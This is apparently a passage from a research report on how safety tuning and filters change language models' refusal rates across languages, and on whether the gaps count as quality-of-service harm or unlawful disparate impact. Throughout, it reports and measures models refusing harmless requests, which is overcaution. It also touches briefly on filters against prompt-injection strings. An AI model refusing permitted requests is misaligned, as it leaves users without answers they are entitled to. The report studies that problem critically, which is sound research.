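| Estonian | 0.4% → 43.6% | 10.2% → 8.8% | 5.6% → 5.2% |
| Swahili | 0.3% → 45.1% | 7.1% → 10.5% | 5.8% → 5.6% |
| Irish | 4.4% → 27.1% | 3.5% → 12.0% | 0.0% → 14.8% |
| Welsh | 5.4% → 7.2% | 3.4% → 10.2% | 2.9% → 13.3% |
| Yorùbá | 0.6% → 9.7% | 0.0% → 27.3% | 0.0% → 14.7% |
| Amharic | 0.6% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 4.3% | 0.0% → 4.5% |

In Apertus, over-refusal rose in only 8 of the 59 other languages: Amharic, Basque, Finnish, Irish, Korean, Swahili, Welsh and Yorùbá. Finnish and Korean have much more data than the other six. Llama shows a similar pattern, although its average barely changed. Its refusals became less common in French, Russian, Chinese and Vietnamese, and more common in Irish, Welsh, Yorùbá, Icelandic and Urdu. In these two models, tuning seems to have shifted over-refusal towards less-resourced languages.

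Olmo doesn't fit that description. Its over-refusal rate rose in 56 of the 59 other languages, and the increases in Estonian, Hungarian and Korean were nearly as large as the one in Swahili. In Amharic, over-refusal fell to zero, but compliance with harmful requests rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Tuning may have taught the model to produce fuller replies in Amharic without teaching it when to refuse. In Swahili, compliance with harmful requests fell from 20.3% to 1.0%, so the extra refusals of harmless requests came with a large gain in safety.

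Figures for single languages are much less certain than the averages. Most of the averages include at least one language with fewer than 30 scored replies. With 30 replies, a measured rate of 27% has a margin of error of ±16 percentage points. The overall shift in Apertus and Llama is more reliable than any single entry in the table.

### Alarming words and familiar phrasing

A model or filter can learn to react to words that often appear in harmful requests, regardless of what the whole request means. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of someone asking how to "kill" a computer process. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a safety filter, reports a related error. The filter treated the mention of a sensitive subject as harmful intent, even in questions about family gatherings or romantic interest. Many of its other apparent false alarms involved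 prompts that arguably deserved a flag.

This mechanism can raise refusals in any language, depending on which languages the training examples are in. If they are in English, the model mainly learns English triggers, which would fit GPT-5.2's refusal of sentences about certain groups in English but not in Swahili. Training in 44 languages can create triggers in all of them. The model then needs enough harmless examples in each language to learn that people often use the same words innocently.

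The form of a request can also trigger refusals. Neuwinger and colleagues noticed that almost all the short requests in their safety data, such as those starting with "Write" or "Explain", were paired with refusals. They therefore added 25,103 short harmless requests with answers, but translated only some of these into the other training languages. English may have had more protection against over-refusal as a result, which could partly explain why over-refusal rose in other languages but not in English. They did not test this explanation. Ning and colleagues suggested a similar one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's oversensitivity in Arabic and Thai.

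### Recognising harm and acting on it

Another possible mechanism is that a model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests less clearly in languages it knows less well. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, measured how well the two groups separate in the numbers that Qwen2.5-14B computes internally for each prompt. The paper used a silhouette score, which is near 1 when each prompt is much closer to its own group than to the other, and near 0 when the groups overlap. English scored 0.356, Belarusian 0.169, Yorùbá 0.085, Tajik 0.065 and Bashkir 0.046.

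*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* argues that poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts is not the whole explanation. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one on a single internal measure of harm more than 85% of the time. But harmful prompts scored lower overall in less-resourced languages, so fewer reached the level at which the models refused. One or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts in the language were often enough to set a better threshold.

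These results are compatible, because two groups can overlap heavily in most respects and still differ consistently in one. However, they lead to different expectations about over-refusal. Overlapping groups would make models refuse more harmless requests and answer more harmful ones. With lower scores, models would refuse fewer requests of either kind. This is closer to what happens in most finished models, which refuse harmless requests more often in English than in less-resourced languages.

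Neither study tests the cases that matter most here, which are harmless prompts that differ from a harmful request by only a few words. Ivanova took her harmless prompts from a set of ordinary instructions, and the other study extended the same set. Those prompts are easy to tell from requests for help with a crime. Prompts that closely resemble a harmful request are much harder to distinguish, and the separation between languages could look quite different for them.

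### How far tuning carries over

Safety tuning in one language often changes a model's behaviour in others, but unevenly. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, cites an earlier finding that tuning on human preferences reduced harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, came closer to making the missing comparison described above. They took two versions of Llama 3.1 that had largely lost the ability to refuse and used DPO to teach them to refuse again. One training set had examples only in English, and another had equal numbers of examples in 12 European languages. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the larger, 70-billion-parameter model still answered.

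| Training | English | Six lower-resource European languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| English only | 0.05% | 9.1% |
| All 12 languages | 0.0% | 0.8% |

English examples thus removed most of the failures in Slovenian and Lithuanian, but left more there than in the other languages. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, had an average failure rate of only 3.3% after English-only training, but the share of its replies in the user's language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Its fluency and correctness also fell, more so in the lower-resource languages.

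The experiment did not measure refusals of harmless requests, but it shows that English-centred tuning can reduce the quality of service in another language without adding refusals. Even a correct refusal may be less useful to people writing in another language if it comes in English. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B almost always refused in English, whatever the language of the request.

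Multilingual tuning does not inevitably increase over-refusal. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) describes a method that changes only the parts of a model used across several languages to handle harmful requests. On tests of over-refusal and general tasks in several languages, the tuned model refused about as rarely as the original.

### Do filters distrust unfamiliar text?

A separate filter might flag text in a language simply because its training data contained little of that language. One type of filter measures how improbable a piece of text is and blocks anything above a limit, since some attacks on AI systems consist of strings that no person would write. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that such a filter could wrongly block naturally unusual text, such as code or web addresses. It could also wrongly block sentences in a language that was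 rare in the underlying model's training data, but the paper reports no comparison between languages.

Tests mostly suggest that more common filters, by contrast, are more likely to miss harmful content in an unfamiliar language than to flag harmless content. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested several filters on requests to write misinformation, all of which the filters should have flagged. One filter flagged fewer than 10% of the requests in Igbo, but often 30% to 50% in other languages. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that filters for Southeast Asian languages mostly missed harmful content, although one model, Gemma-3-27B, was overcautious.

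Safety filters are sometimes compared to AI-text detectors, which wrongly flag the work of non-native English writers more often than that of native ones. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) attributes this to detectors flagging text that is too predictable, reasoning that non-native writers stick more closely to standard sentence patterns. The case shows that a rule that doesn't mention language can still burden one group of writers more. But it is weak evidence that safety filters do the same to less-resourced languages, because these detectors penalize predictable text rather than unusual text.

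### Weak comprehension as a rival cause

A model can also serve a language badly because it learned little of it in pretraining. The text developers collect for smaller languages is often scarce and mislabelled. *FineWeb2* (2025), which documents a large web dataset, reports that a closely related larger language sometimes makes up more than 90% of the text collected for a smaller one. About a third of some 1,900 languages had contamination scores above 10%, and their text needed further filtering. Tokenisation can add to the problem, as Akinode and colleagues suspect it does in Amharic.

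Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate such causes statistically. They adapted a method from educational testing, where it distinguishes a pupil's ability from the difficulty of a question. For a harmful request, the log-odds of a safe reply are:

α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]

Here θ is the model's general tendency to respond safely, and δ adjusts it for the language. The term β is the difficulty of the request itself, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is any extra difficulty this request has in this language. The weight α is larger for requests that better distinguish safer models from less safe ones.

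Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Incomprehension also looked rare. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of it only in the Grok models, where an automatic grader blamed it for 2.2% of replies. But Akinode and colleagues found that Grok 3 deflected 31.5% of harmless prompts in six African languages. Both results may be right, because the studies share only one of those languages, Swahili, and they define and grade the failure differently. Incomprehension may be a major problem in Yorùbá even if it is a minor one in Bengali or Javanese.

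The equation cannot separate the effects of safety tuning from those of pretraining. A model might respond less safely in Swahili because its safety examples were in English, or because it knows little Swahili, and either would affect δ. More careful analysis of finished models cannot replace a comparison with the same models before safety tuning.

### An earlier case in African American English

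By 2021, researchers had found that one safety intervention made language models worse for speakers of African American English. The main concern then was that models repeated the insults and slurs in their training text, and developers reduced this by "detoxifying" them. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification techniques to GPT-2 and compared the results on harmless tweets in African American English and equivalent tweets in what they call White-aligned English.

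The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when a model gives a text low probability. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English tweets as on White-aligned English tweets. One detoxification technique had adjustable strength, and at the strongest settings this ratio rose to almost 400. A second technique roughly doubled perplexity on harmless White-aligned English tweets, but multiplied it by 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

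Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare continuations from the original and detoxified models for 100 tweet openings, half of them in African American English. The detoxified models wrote worse continuations in general, and the decline was greater for the African American English openings. The largest drop was in how well the continuations stayed on topic.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels in the training data. Crowdworkers who did not know African American English often judged it toxic, and many truly toxic comments were about minority groups. The techniques therefore made models avoid the dialect and the names of the groups along with the abuse, much as alarming words can make a model refuse a harmless request.

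The study is a strong precedent because it compares the same model with and without detoxification, and at several strengths. Pretraining produced the original threefold difference, and detoxification made it much larger. But these techniques steered a small model away from certain kinds of text, whereas current safety tuning teaches a model to decline requests. The labelling error that Xu and colleagues describe may also be less common between languages such as English and Yorùbá, which share far less vocabulary than standard English and its dialects do.

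### How much tuning explains

The most recent tuning can largely determine the refusal gap, whatever tuning came before. Neuwinger and colleagues gave the same supervised tuning to three versions of Apertus-8B: the pretrained model, a version partway through its developer's own tuning, and the finished release. Afterwards, the three refused 9.0%, 9.3% and 10.2% of harmless requests in English, and 13.5%, 13.2% and 13.4% on average across languages. The finished release had refused twice as often in English as in other languages before this tuning, but afterwards it refused less often in English than on average. Tuning the pretrained model on the safety data alone, without the general instruction data, gave similar rates of 10.1% in English and 12.5% on average, so the general data do not seem to explain the change.

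What a model learned before tuning still matters. The finished versions of Apertus, Llama and Olmo received similar training data and ended the supervised stage with English rates between 6% and 10%, but their averages in other languages were 13.4%, 14.1% and 28.4%. Apertus was designed to be multilingual, while Olmo is mainly an English model, which may be why similar data made Olmo so much more cautious in other languages. The training runs also differed in other ways, including the amount of data, so this comparison is only suggestive.

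Tuning is also a likely cause of the more common pattern, in which English speakers get more refusals. After supervised tuning by its own developer, Olmo-3-7B refused 45.5% of harmless requests in English on the second test set and 12.0% on average. The developer's later tuning stages cut these rates to 12.9% and 3.1%. The gap shrank from 33 points to 10 during tuning, so it is very unlikely to be a fixed property of the languages. There is no reliable rate from before supervised tuning, so the figures do not show how much of the original gap it created.

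Pretraining is the most likely main cause of deflection, since deflection is most common in languages with little training text and a model can deflect without having learned to refuse. Safety interventions may still add to it. Krasnodębska and colleagues' smaller model replied in the wrong language more often after tuning, and the detoxified versions of GPT-2 went off topic more in African American English. To measure how much these interventions add, researchers would need to count deflections before and after safety tuning in the same model and languages.

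## Is the difference a quality-of-service harm?

When an AI system gives one language community fewer useful answers than another, the difference is usually a quality-of-service harm, whether or not safety tuning caused it. But a difference in refusal rates alone does not show which community is worse served. People who get fewer refusals may also get more replies that don't answer the question and less protection from harmful answers.

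### Where the term comes from

In 2017, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and others divided the harms of automated systems into two types. An allocative harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. A representational harm arises when a system portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) used this division to sort 146 papers on bias in language technology, and counted differences in performance between groups as representational harms.

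Unequal performance does not fit well under representational harm, because a system can misunderstand people without portraying them badly. It does not fit well under allocative harm either, since language and image systems seldom decide who gets a job or a loan, as *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) points out. Microsoft's *Fairlearn* (2020), which presents a toolkit for measuring unfairness, lists unequal quality of service as a separate type of harm. Its example is a facial recognition system that does not consistently recognise people with particular skin tones.

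Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* and made quality-of-service harm one of five main types of harm. They define it as a system disproportionately underperforming for certain groups, along lines such as disability, ethnicity, gender identity and race. They describe three effects on users: a feeling of not belonging, extra work to make the system function, and the loss of some or all of its benefits.

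Researchers still do not agree on the classification. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) classifies unequal service as an allocative harm. Since 2020, researchers have therefore placed the same failure in each of the three categories.

### One refusal, three harms

Suppose a woman asks a housing office's chatbot, in Hausa, how to appeal against a decision to stop her rent support. The chatbot refuses to answer, though it answers the same question in English. Depending on the details, the refusal could be any of the three harms.

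| Harm | What would make the refusal an example |
|---|---|
| Quality-of-service | The chatbot works less well in Hausa, so she has to rephrase, translate or visit the office |
| Allocative | She misses the deadline for appeals and loses the money |
| Representational | The chatbot says it cannot assist with benefit fraud, as if a Hausa speaker's appeal were a crime |

All three harms could occur at once. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, expect unequal service to lead to both of the other harms. The representational harm is the hardest to establish from a single reply because, under the definition in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025), the reply would have to help entrench a harmful social hierarchy.

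The boundary between quality-of-service harm and allocative harm depends on the definition. Fairlearn's current guide, *Fairness in Machine Learning*, includes withholding information among allocative harms. By that definition, almost any refusal to answer a factual question is allocative. Shelby and colleagues link allocative harm to areas that affect material well-being, such as housing, employment and healthcare. Their definition is more useful here because it distinguishes refusing to give a recipe from refusing to answer a question about an appeal.

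### Speech recognition as the standard example

Researchers often illustrate quality-of-service harm with speech-to-text software. Its usual measure is the word error rate, the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number spoken. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 study of five commercial systems, in which the average rate was 35% for African American speakers and 19% for white speakers.

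Newer software makes fewer errors, but the difference remains. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compared nine models and found that each had its highest error rate for Black speakers. The difference was statistically significant in all but one, a version of OpenAI's speech model Whisper, which had error rates of 10.3% for Black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers.

Error rates do not measure how errors affect people. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in four parts of the United States. When a voice system failed to recognize their speech, 82.8% repeated themselves and 49.8% stopped using the technology. Some blamed themselves, including one who said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." Speakers of standard American English also have to repeat themselves sometimes, and the survey had no comparison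 group, so it does not show how much greater the burden is for speakers of underrepresented dialects.

Over-refusal and deflection are like speech recognition errors in that they rarely help anyone. The comparison fits refusals in general poorly, because refusing a harmful request can protect people.

### The argument and its premises

The case for calling a difference between languages a quality-of-service harm, and for holding the provider responsible, has four premises:

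1. A group receives worse service than others.
2. The group is socially significant.
3. The service matters to its members.
4. The difference is attributable to a choice of the provider.

The premise that one language community gets worse service has to be tested for each system, because the answer varies. Speakers of African languages got worse service than English speakers from most of the models that Akinode and colleagues tested, but the reverse was true for GPT-5.2.

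Whether a difference counts as a harm also depends on its size. Fairlearn recommends bounded group loss, which sets a limit on the average error in every group. In its Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft (2022) tells teams to choose their own maximum difference between groups, as well as any minimum level that all groups should reach. If a system fails on 4% of harmless requests in English and 9% in Swahili, it meets a limit of 10% but exceeds a maximum difference of 3 percentage points. A limit alone ensures that every group gets adequate service, but it allows a system to serve some groups much better than others.

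**Social significance.** Language communities are socially significant because language is closely tied to ethnicity, nationality and class. People who type without capital letters might also get worse answers, but few would call them a social group. Fairlearn's examples of features by which to compare groups include being a native speaker of a particular language. "Speakers of less-resourced languages" is a looser category. Estonian and Hausa speakers have little in common beyond a shortage of data, and a model can serve one community well and the other badly. The case for calling the difference a quality-of-service harm is therefore stronger when it concerns a particular language community.

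**Importance.** A refused birthday poem matters less than a refused question about medicine, although Microsoft notes that even minor harms can add up to a heavy burden. Low use of a service in a language does not prove that the service matters little to its speakers, because people may avoid it when it works badly. Half of Liang and Wassink's respondents had at times stopped using speech recognition, yet 63.3% said they would pay for speech recognition that handled their dialects better.

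A provider's choices can contribute to the difference at several points. Lin and colleagues use an older classification that divides bias by when it arises. Pre-existing bias comes from society, technical bias comes from design, and emergent bias comes from using a system in conditions its designers did not expect. A shortage of Hausa text would be a pre-existing cause. Setting a refusal threshold on English prompts would be a technical cause, and using an English-tested filter on Hausa would be an emergent one. The provider chose the threshold and where to use the filter, but it did not create the shortage.

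### Does the cause matter?

The first three premises are enough to call the difference a quality-of-service harm, and the premise about choice is needed only to hold the provider responsible. Microsoft defines unfairness by its effects on people because its causes are hard to separate and often make one another worse. This is reasonable from the user's side, since someone who can't get an answer in Amharic loses the same thing whether the cause is safety tuning, a filter or too little Amharic text in pretraining.

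Other definitions consider the provider's role. Shelby and colleagues trace quality-of-service harms to choices that optimise a system for the users its developers imagine. Microsoft's standard covers only differences that the company "can remedy by building the system differently". Neither definition requires safety tuning to be the cause. A developer could also be responsible for failing to collect more data, test more languages or replace a filter.

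Whether safety tuning caused the problem affects who should fix it and how. Additional tuning has changed the refusal gap in experiments, so a developer that tunes a model is at least partly responsible for the resulting gap. If the refusals come from an operator's instructions, the operator should change those instructions. If the replies are off-target because the model handles the language poorly, less safety tuning would probably not help.

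### Five objections

A quality-of-service harm is defined by comparison with other users, so a poor chatbot in Yorùbá can cause one even if it is better than none. Whether people are also worse off than before depends on what the system replaced. Suppose an office's telephone staff could answer 90 of every 100 questions in either English or Yorùbá, and the office replaces them with a chatbot that answers 95 in English and 60 in Yorùbá. Yorùbá speakers now get 30 fewer answers per 100 questions, while English speakers get 5 more.

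If the telephone line stays open, Yorùbá speakers lose nothing unless they act on a wrong answer. When they lose nothing, "harm" seems too strong a word for receiving a smaller benefit. But the service is still unequal, and the provider may still have a reason to improve it.

Being able to switch to English reduces the harm but does not remove it. Many users cannot switch, even in countries such as Malawi where English is an official language. For those who can, translating a question and checking the reply takes work, and Shelby and colleagues count extra work as a form of quality-of-service harm. The evidence on how much work this takes is indirect, because Liang and Wassink studied people adjusting their dialect for voice systems, not chatbot users changing languages.

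An over-refusal is a refusal of a harmless request, so it protects no one. It could still be argued that a cautious policy protects people overall, even though it causes some over-refusals. This can justify a certain rate of over-refusal, but not a higher rate in one language, unless the risks are greater in that language or the system is less able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) allows for such reasons in its related idea of "capability fairness", which requires performance to be equal between groups or "justifiably different". If the reason is the system's own weakness, it may justify caution for now, but it doesn't excuse leaving the weakness in place.

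Whether a provider promised equal quality affects how much blame it deserves, but not whether its users get worse service. Some providers have come close to making such a promise. Microsoft's standard sets the goal of "a similar quality of service for identified demographic groups". This goal is weaker than it sounds, because the company's teams decide which groups to prioritise and can record factors that justify a remaining difference.

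The standard also requires Microsoft to tell customers about known gaps. Microsoft warns, for example, that its filters may work less well outside eight languages. This warning gives the business or public body that buys the filter a chance to test it, which shifts some of the responsibility to that customer. A user writing in Hausa will probably never see the warning, so it does little to help them.

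**One objection is that the cause is a shortage of data in the language.** This shortage limits what any developer can do, and equal quality may be out of reach for now in the smallest languages. But developers partly choose how much data they have, and Microsoft tells its teams to collect data to close gaps. Some improvements also need little data. For instance, a few labelled examples can be enough to set a better refusal threshold for a language. Even a developer that can't improve the model can warn users or direct them to a person. The objection therefore reduces a provider's responsibility most when the provider has tried such measures and the gap remains.

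### When protection is unequal

Safety is part of the service, so a system can also serve a community worse by refusing too little. *Evaluating and Mitigating Linguistic Discrimination in Large Language Models* (2025) treats unequal safety and unequal answer quality as two kinds of discrimination. It tested four older models on ordinary factual questions and scored their answers against reference answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores averaged 0.149 in English, Danish, Czech and Slovenian, and 0.034 in Kannada, Southern Pashto, Tajik and Telugu. These seem to be the best and worst of 74 languages, so the typical difference is smaller.

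Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, argue that speakers of less-resourced languages get more harmful and less relevant answers. They cite a 2024 test of GPT-4, in which the share of harmful answers rose from 1% in English to 35% in less-resourced languages, while success at following instructions fell from nearly 100% to about 80%. They also argue that AI systems refuse these speakers' harmless questions more often. But the rate of following instructions doesn't measure refusals, and the 2026 tests of harmless prompts mostly found the opposite.

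Whether fewer refusals make up for weaker protection depends on how bad a harmful answer is. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, Olmo-3.1-32B refused 11.7% of harmless requests in English, compared with 4.6% on average. It answered no harmful requests in English, but it answered 13.7% of the translated ones. The table applies these rates to an invented mix of 1,000 harmless requests and 20 harmful ones.

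| | English | Other languages, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 117 | 46 |
| Harmful requests answered | 0 | 2.7 |

The other languages have 71 fewer wrongful refusals than English and 2.7 more harmful answers. If a harmful answer is more than about 26 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, English speakers have the better service. If 2 of the requests were harmful instead of 20, a harmful answer would have to be about 260 times as bad. The test prompts were deliberately difficult, so these numbers illustrate the trade-off but do not estimate its size in ordinary use.

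The table also leaves out deflections, or off-target replies. If the deflection rate for harmless requests were more than 7.1 percentage points higher in another language than in English, it would outweigh the advantage in refusals, even before counting harmful answers. In Akinode and colleagues' tests of other models, the difference was 5 points for Swahili and 26 for Yorùbá. A system that refuses Yorùbá speakers less often could therefore easily serve them worse than English speakers.

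A single total also doesn't show who is harmed. Wrongly refusing a harmless question harms the person who asked it, while a harmful answer more often hurts someone else, who may never have used the system. If a chatbot writes abuse in Javanese about an ethnic minority, the most likely victims are people who live among Javanese speakers. Their safety is part of what the system provides to that community, and user satisfaction surveys would not measure it.

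### Three cases

Judging by Akinode and colleagues' results, someone who speaks Yorùbá and English equally well would usually get more answers by switching to English, though with GPT-5.2 she might get fewer. Many replies that would have missed the point in Yorùbá would instead decline to help in English.

She mostly loses the time it takes to try again, though she may also feel that the service was not made for people like her. This is a mild quality-of-service harm. It grows if she has to switch languages every day or gives up using Yorùbá for such questions.

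A man who speaks only Zulu, and so can't switch languages, asks an AI system whether he can take two medicines together. If the system refuses, it is at least clear that he needs to ask someone else. That isn't clear if he gets a fluent wrong answer, so a system that seldom refuses him could be more dangerous than one that refuses more often.

The models in *HealMed* rarely refused medical questions, even in Zulu, so refusal rates are a poor measure of how well they would serve Zulu speakers. A better measure is how often Zulu speakers get a correct answer, followed by how often they get a wrong one without warning. A refusal does much more harm to someone with no pharmacist nearby than to someone in a city. If that person goes without treatment as a result, the quality-of-service harm also becomes an allocative one.

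Some harms are local, so a community may want stricter refusals in its own language. Lucas and colleagues give the examples of caste slurs in South Asia and ethnic targeting in East Africa, which safety training based on English may miss, and propose that affected communities help specify what counts as harmful. Suppose speakers of a language ask a developer to refuse jokes based on a local slur, and the developer agrees. Refusals in that language rise, and the new refusals also appear as over-refusals if a test set made elsewhere labels the jokes harmless. Yet the community is getting the service it asked for, and equal refusal rates would serve it worse.

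It is hard to decide who speaks for the community. Lucas and colleagues describe GPT-4 refusing a Javanese student's question about the mass killings in Indonesia in 1965–66, while answering the same question in English. A majority, or a government claiming to represent one, might want a rule that blocks the whole subject. At least 22 countries already require automated content moderation, which Lucas and colleagues warn could be used for censorship. A stricter rule can therefore serve the people a slur targets well and still be a quality-of-service harm to a student who speaks the same language. To serve both, the developer would need a model that understands the language well enough to refuse the abuse and still answer questions about the history.

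## Could it be unlawful disparate impact?

A refusal gap could be unlawful in some places, depending on who runs the chatbot and what people use it for. Disparate impact is an American legal doctrine against neutral rules or practices that burden a protected group more than others, even if no one intended to discriminate. In December 2025, the US Department of Justice stopped applying it to the bodies it funds, but California and New Jersey have kept it. The European Union and Britain have a similar doctrine called indirect discrimination. No court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's unequal refusals break any of these laws.

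### The test from Griggs

The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which Black workers at a North Carolina power station challenged their employer's rules. Until 1965, the company had openly kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department. When it ended that policy, it required a high-school diploma for transfers out of that department, and later let workers qualify by passing two aptitude tests instead. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

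The U.S. Supreme Court did not dispute that the company had no intent to discriminate, but it ruled against the company because the requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers and had not been shown to relate to the work. White employees hired before the diploma rule had continued to do their jobs well without diplomas.

Later decisions and a 1991 statute completed the test for employment, and other areas of law use similar versions:

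1. The person suing shows that a neutral practice has a disproportionate effect on a protected group.
2. The defendant shows that the practice is necessary for a legitimate purpose.
3. If the defendant succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

### Showing a disproportionate effect

Suppose a county builds a benefits chatbot on Llama-3.3-70B. In Neuwinger and colleagues' test, that model refused 0.7% of harmless prompts in English and 12.6% in Spanish, a rate 18 times as high. But it answered 99.3% of the English prompts and 87.4% of the Spanish ones, a ratio of 0.88, so the difference would pass the four-fifths rule, which sets the threshold at 0.8.

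The size of the disparity also depends on which groups are compared. A claim based on national origin would concern Hispanic residents, not everyone who writes in Spanish. If 30% of the county's Hispanic users write in Spanish and the rest in English, the chatbot refuses about 4.3% of the group's harmless questions. That is six times the rate for questions in English, compared with 18 times for questions in Spanish.

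The county would also challenge the evidence, because few residents send a benefits office anything like Neuwinger and colleagues' prompts, and human raters disputed many of the "harmless" labels. A resident would have a much stronger case with a test based on real benefits questions and checked by Spanish speakers.

She would also have to identify a practice that causes the difference. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), a housing case, the Supreme Court rejected claims that rest on a statistical disparity without a policy that causes it. If she challenges the safety filter, she has to show that it caused the refusals. She could instead challenge the county's decision to replace its staff with this chatbot. The exact technical cause would then matter less, and off-target replies would count as well as refusals. Speakers of many African languages would probably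 need this broader challenge, since off-target replies are their main problem.

English speakers would struggle to use the doctrine, even though many models refuse them more often. People of every national origin write in English, so a high refusal rate in English doesn't clearly burden one origin more than another. This difficulty remains even though *Griggs* condemns preference for "any group, minority or majority".

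### Safety as a justification

Safety is a legitimate purpose, but the county would have to show that its refusals serve that purpose. Duke Power had adopted its tests "without meaningful study", on an executive's judgement that they would improve the workforce. A county that uses a filter in a language in which nobody has tested it is in a similar position, because it may believe that the filter prevents harm in that language but has no evidence.

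The county's English service could also undermine the defence. If the chatbot tells English speakers how to appeal against a benefits decision, the county can hardly argue that the same answer is dangerous in Spanish.

A developer has a better defence when extra refusals come with a real gain in safety, as they did in Swahili when Neuwinger and colleagues gave Olmo-3-7B more safety tuning. A court might accept that some increase in wrongful refusals was necessary, but whether it had to be as large as Olmo's would depend on the alternatives available to the developer.

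### When a better filter counts as an alternative

The table compares a county's current filter with two invented alternatives.

| | Harmless questions refused in English | Harmless questions refused in Spanish | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current filter | 2% | 12% | 5% |
| Filter A | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| Filter B | 2% | 3% | 8% |

Filter A is a clear alternative because it protects people equally well with a much smaller gap. Its price could still matter, because four Supreme Court justices wrote in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank* (1988) that cost and other burdens help determine whether an alternative is as effective as the original practice. A lower price would strengthen the case for filter A, but a cheaper filter with the same gap as the original would not be a less discriminatory alternative.

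Filter B is harder to judge because it misses more harmful requests. It would probably fail under *Watson*'s approach of looking for an equally effective alternative, but it might succeed in New Jersey. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the state removed the words "equally effective" from its final rules, explaining that an alternative need not match the challenged practice in every way.

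There may be real alternatives. Qwen3.5-27B made few errors of either kind on Neuwinger and colleagues' main test, but it refused many more harmless prompts in a second set. A defendant could therefore argue that its advantage depends on the test. Adjusting the refusal threshold for each language would be cheaper than changing models, but a county would first need to test the adjustment on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

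### From language to national origin

Federal civil rights statutes generally protect national origin but do not mention language. The Supreme Court connected the two in *Lau v. Nichols* (1974). San Francisco's schools taught about 1,800 students of Chinese ancestry in English, which they did not speak, without extra help. The Court held that this violated Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. It reasoned that providing the same teachers and textbooks was not equal treatment if some students could not understand them. The Court relied partly on a federal regulation against practices with a discriminatory effect, so the students did not have to prove intent.

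Other courts have limited the connection between language and national origin. In *Soberal-Perez v. Heckler* (1983), a federal appeals court rejected a constitutional challenge to English-only Social Security notices, reasoning that language by itself does not identify a specially protected class. In *Garcia v. Spun Steak* (1993), another appeals court held that an English-only rule at work did not generally harm bilingual employees, because they could comply with it. A county could make the same argument about residents who can retype a question in English, but someone who speaks only Spanish would have a stronger claim.

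*Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) then made Title VI much harder to use. Alabama offered its driving test only in English, and Martha Sandoval, a Spanish speaker, sued under the Justice Department's regulation on discriminatory effects. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that private individuals can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination, not to enforce that regulation. Federal agencies could still enforce their own rules on effects, but residents could not force them to.

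### What remains of federal law

In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It directed agencies to give such cases low priority and the Attorney General to begin repealing Title VI's disparate-impact regulations.

The Department of Justice (2025) repealed its Title VI disparate-impact rules on 10 December 2025, without inviting public comment. It deleted the ban on "criteria or methods of administration" that have a discriminatory effect, the provision that would best fit a chatbot. It argued, among other things, that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination and that liability for effects pushes organisations to treat people differently by race. Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues (2025), lawyers at Jenner & Block, explain in *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability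 Under Title VI. What's Next?* that the department will no longer investigate disparate-impact claims.

The repeal may change less in practice than on paper. The department describes its enforcement since *Sandoval* as "minimal and sporadic". It had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and reviews of its funding recipients in the financial years 2020 to 2024, and it does not record how many concerned only disparate impact.

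Its new rule also covers only organisations it funds. A county benefits office may get its money from other federal agencies, many of which wrote similar regulations. Those regulations remain in force until the agencies change them, but the order makes enforcement unlikely.

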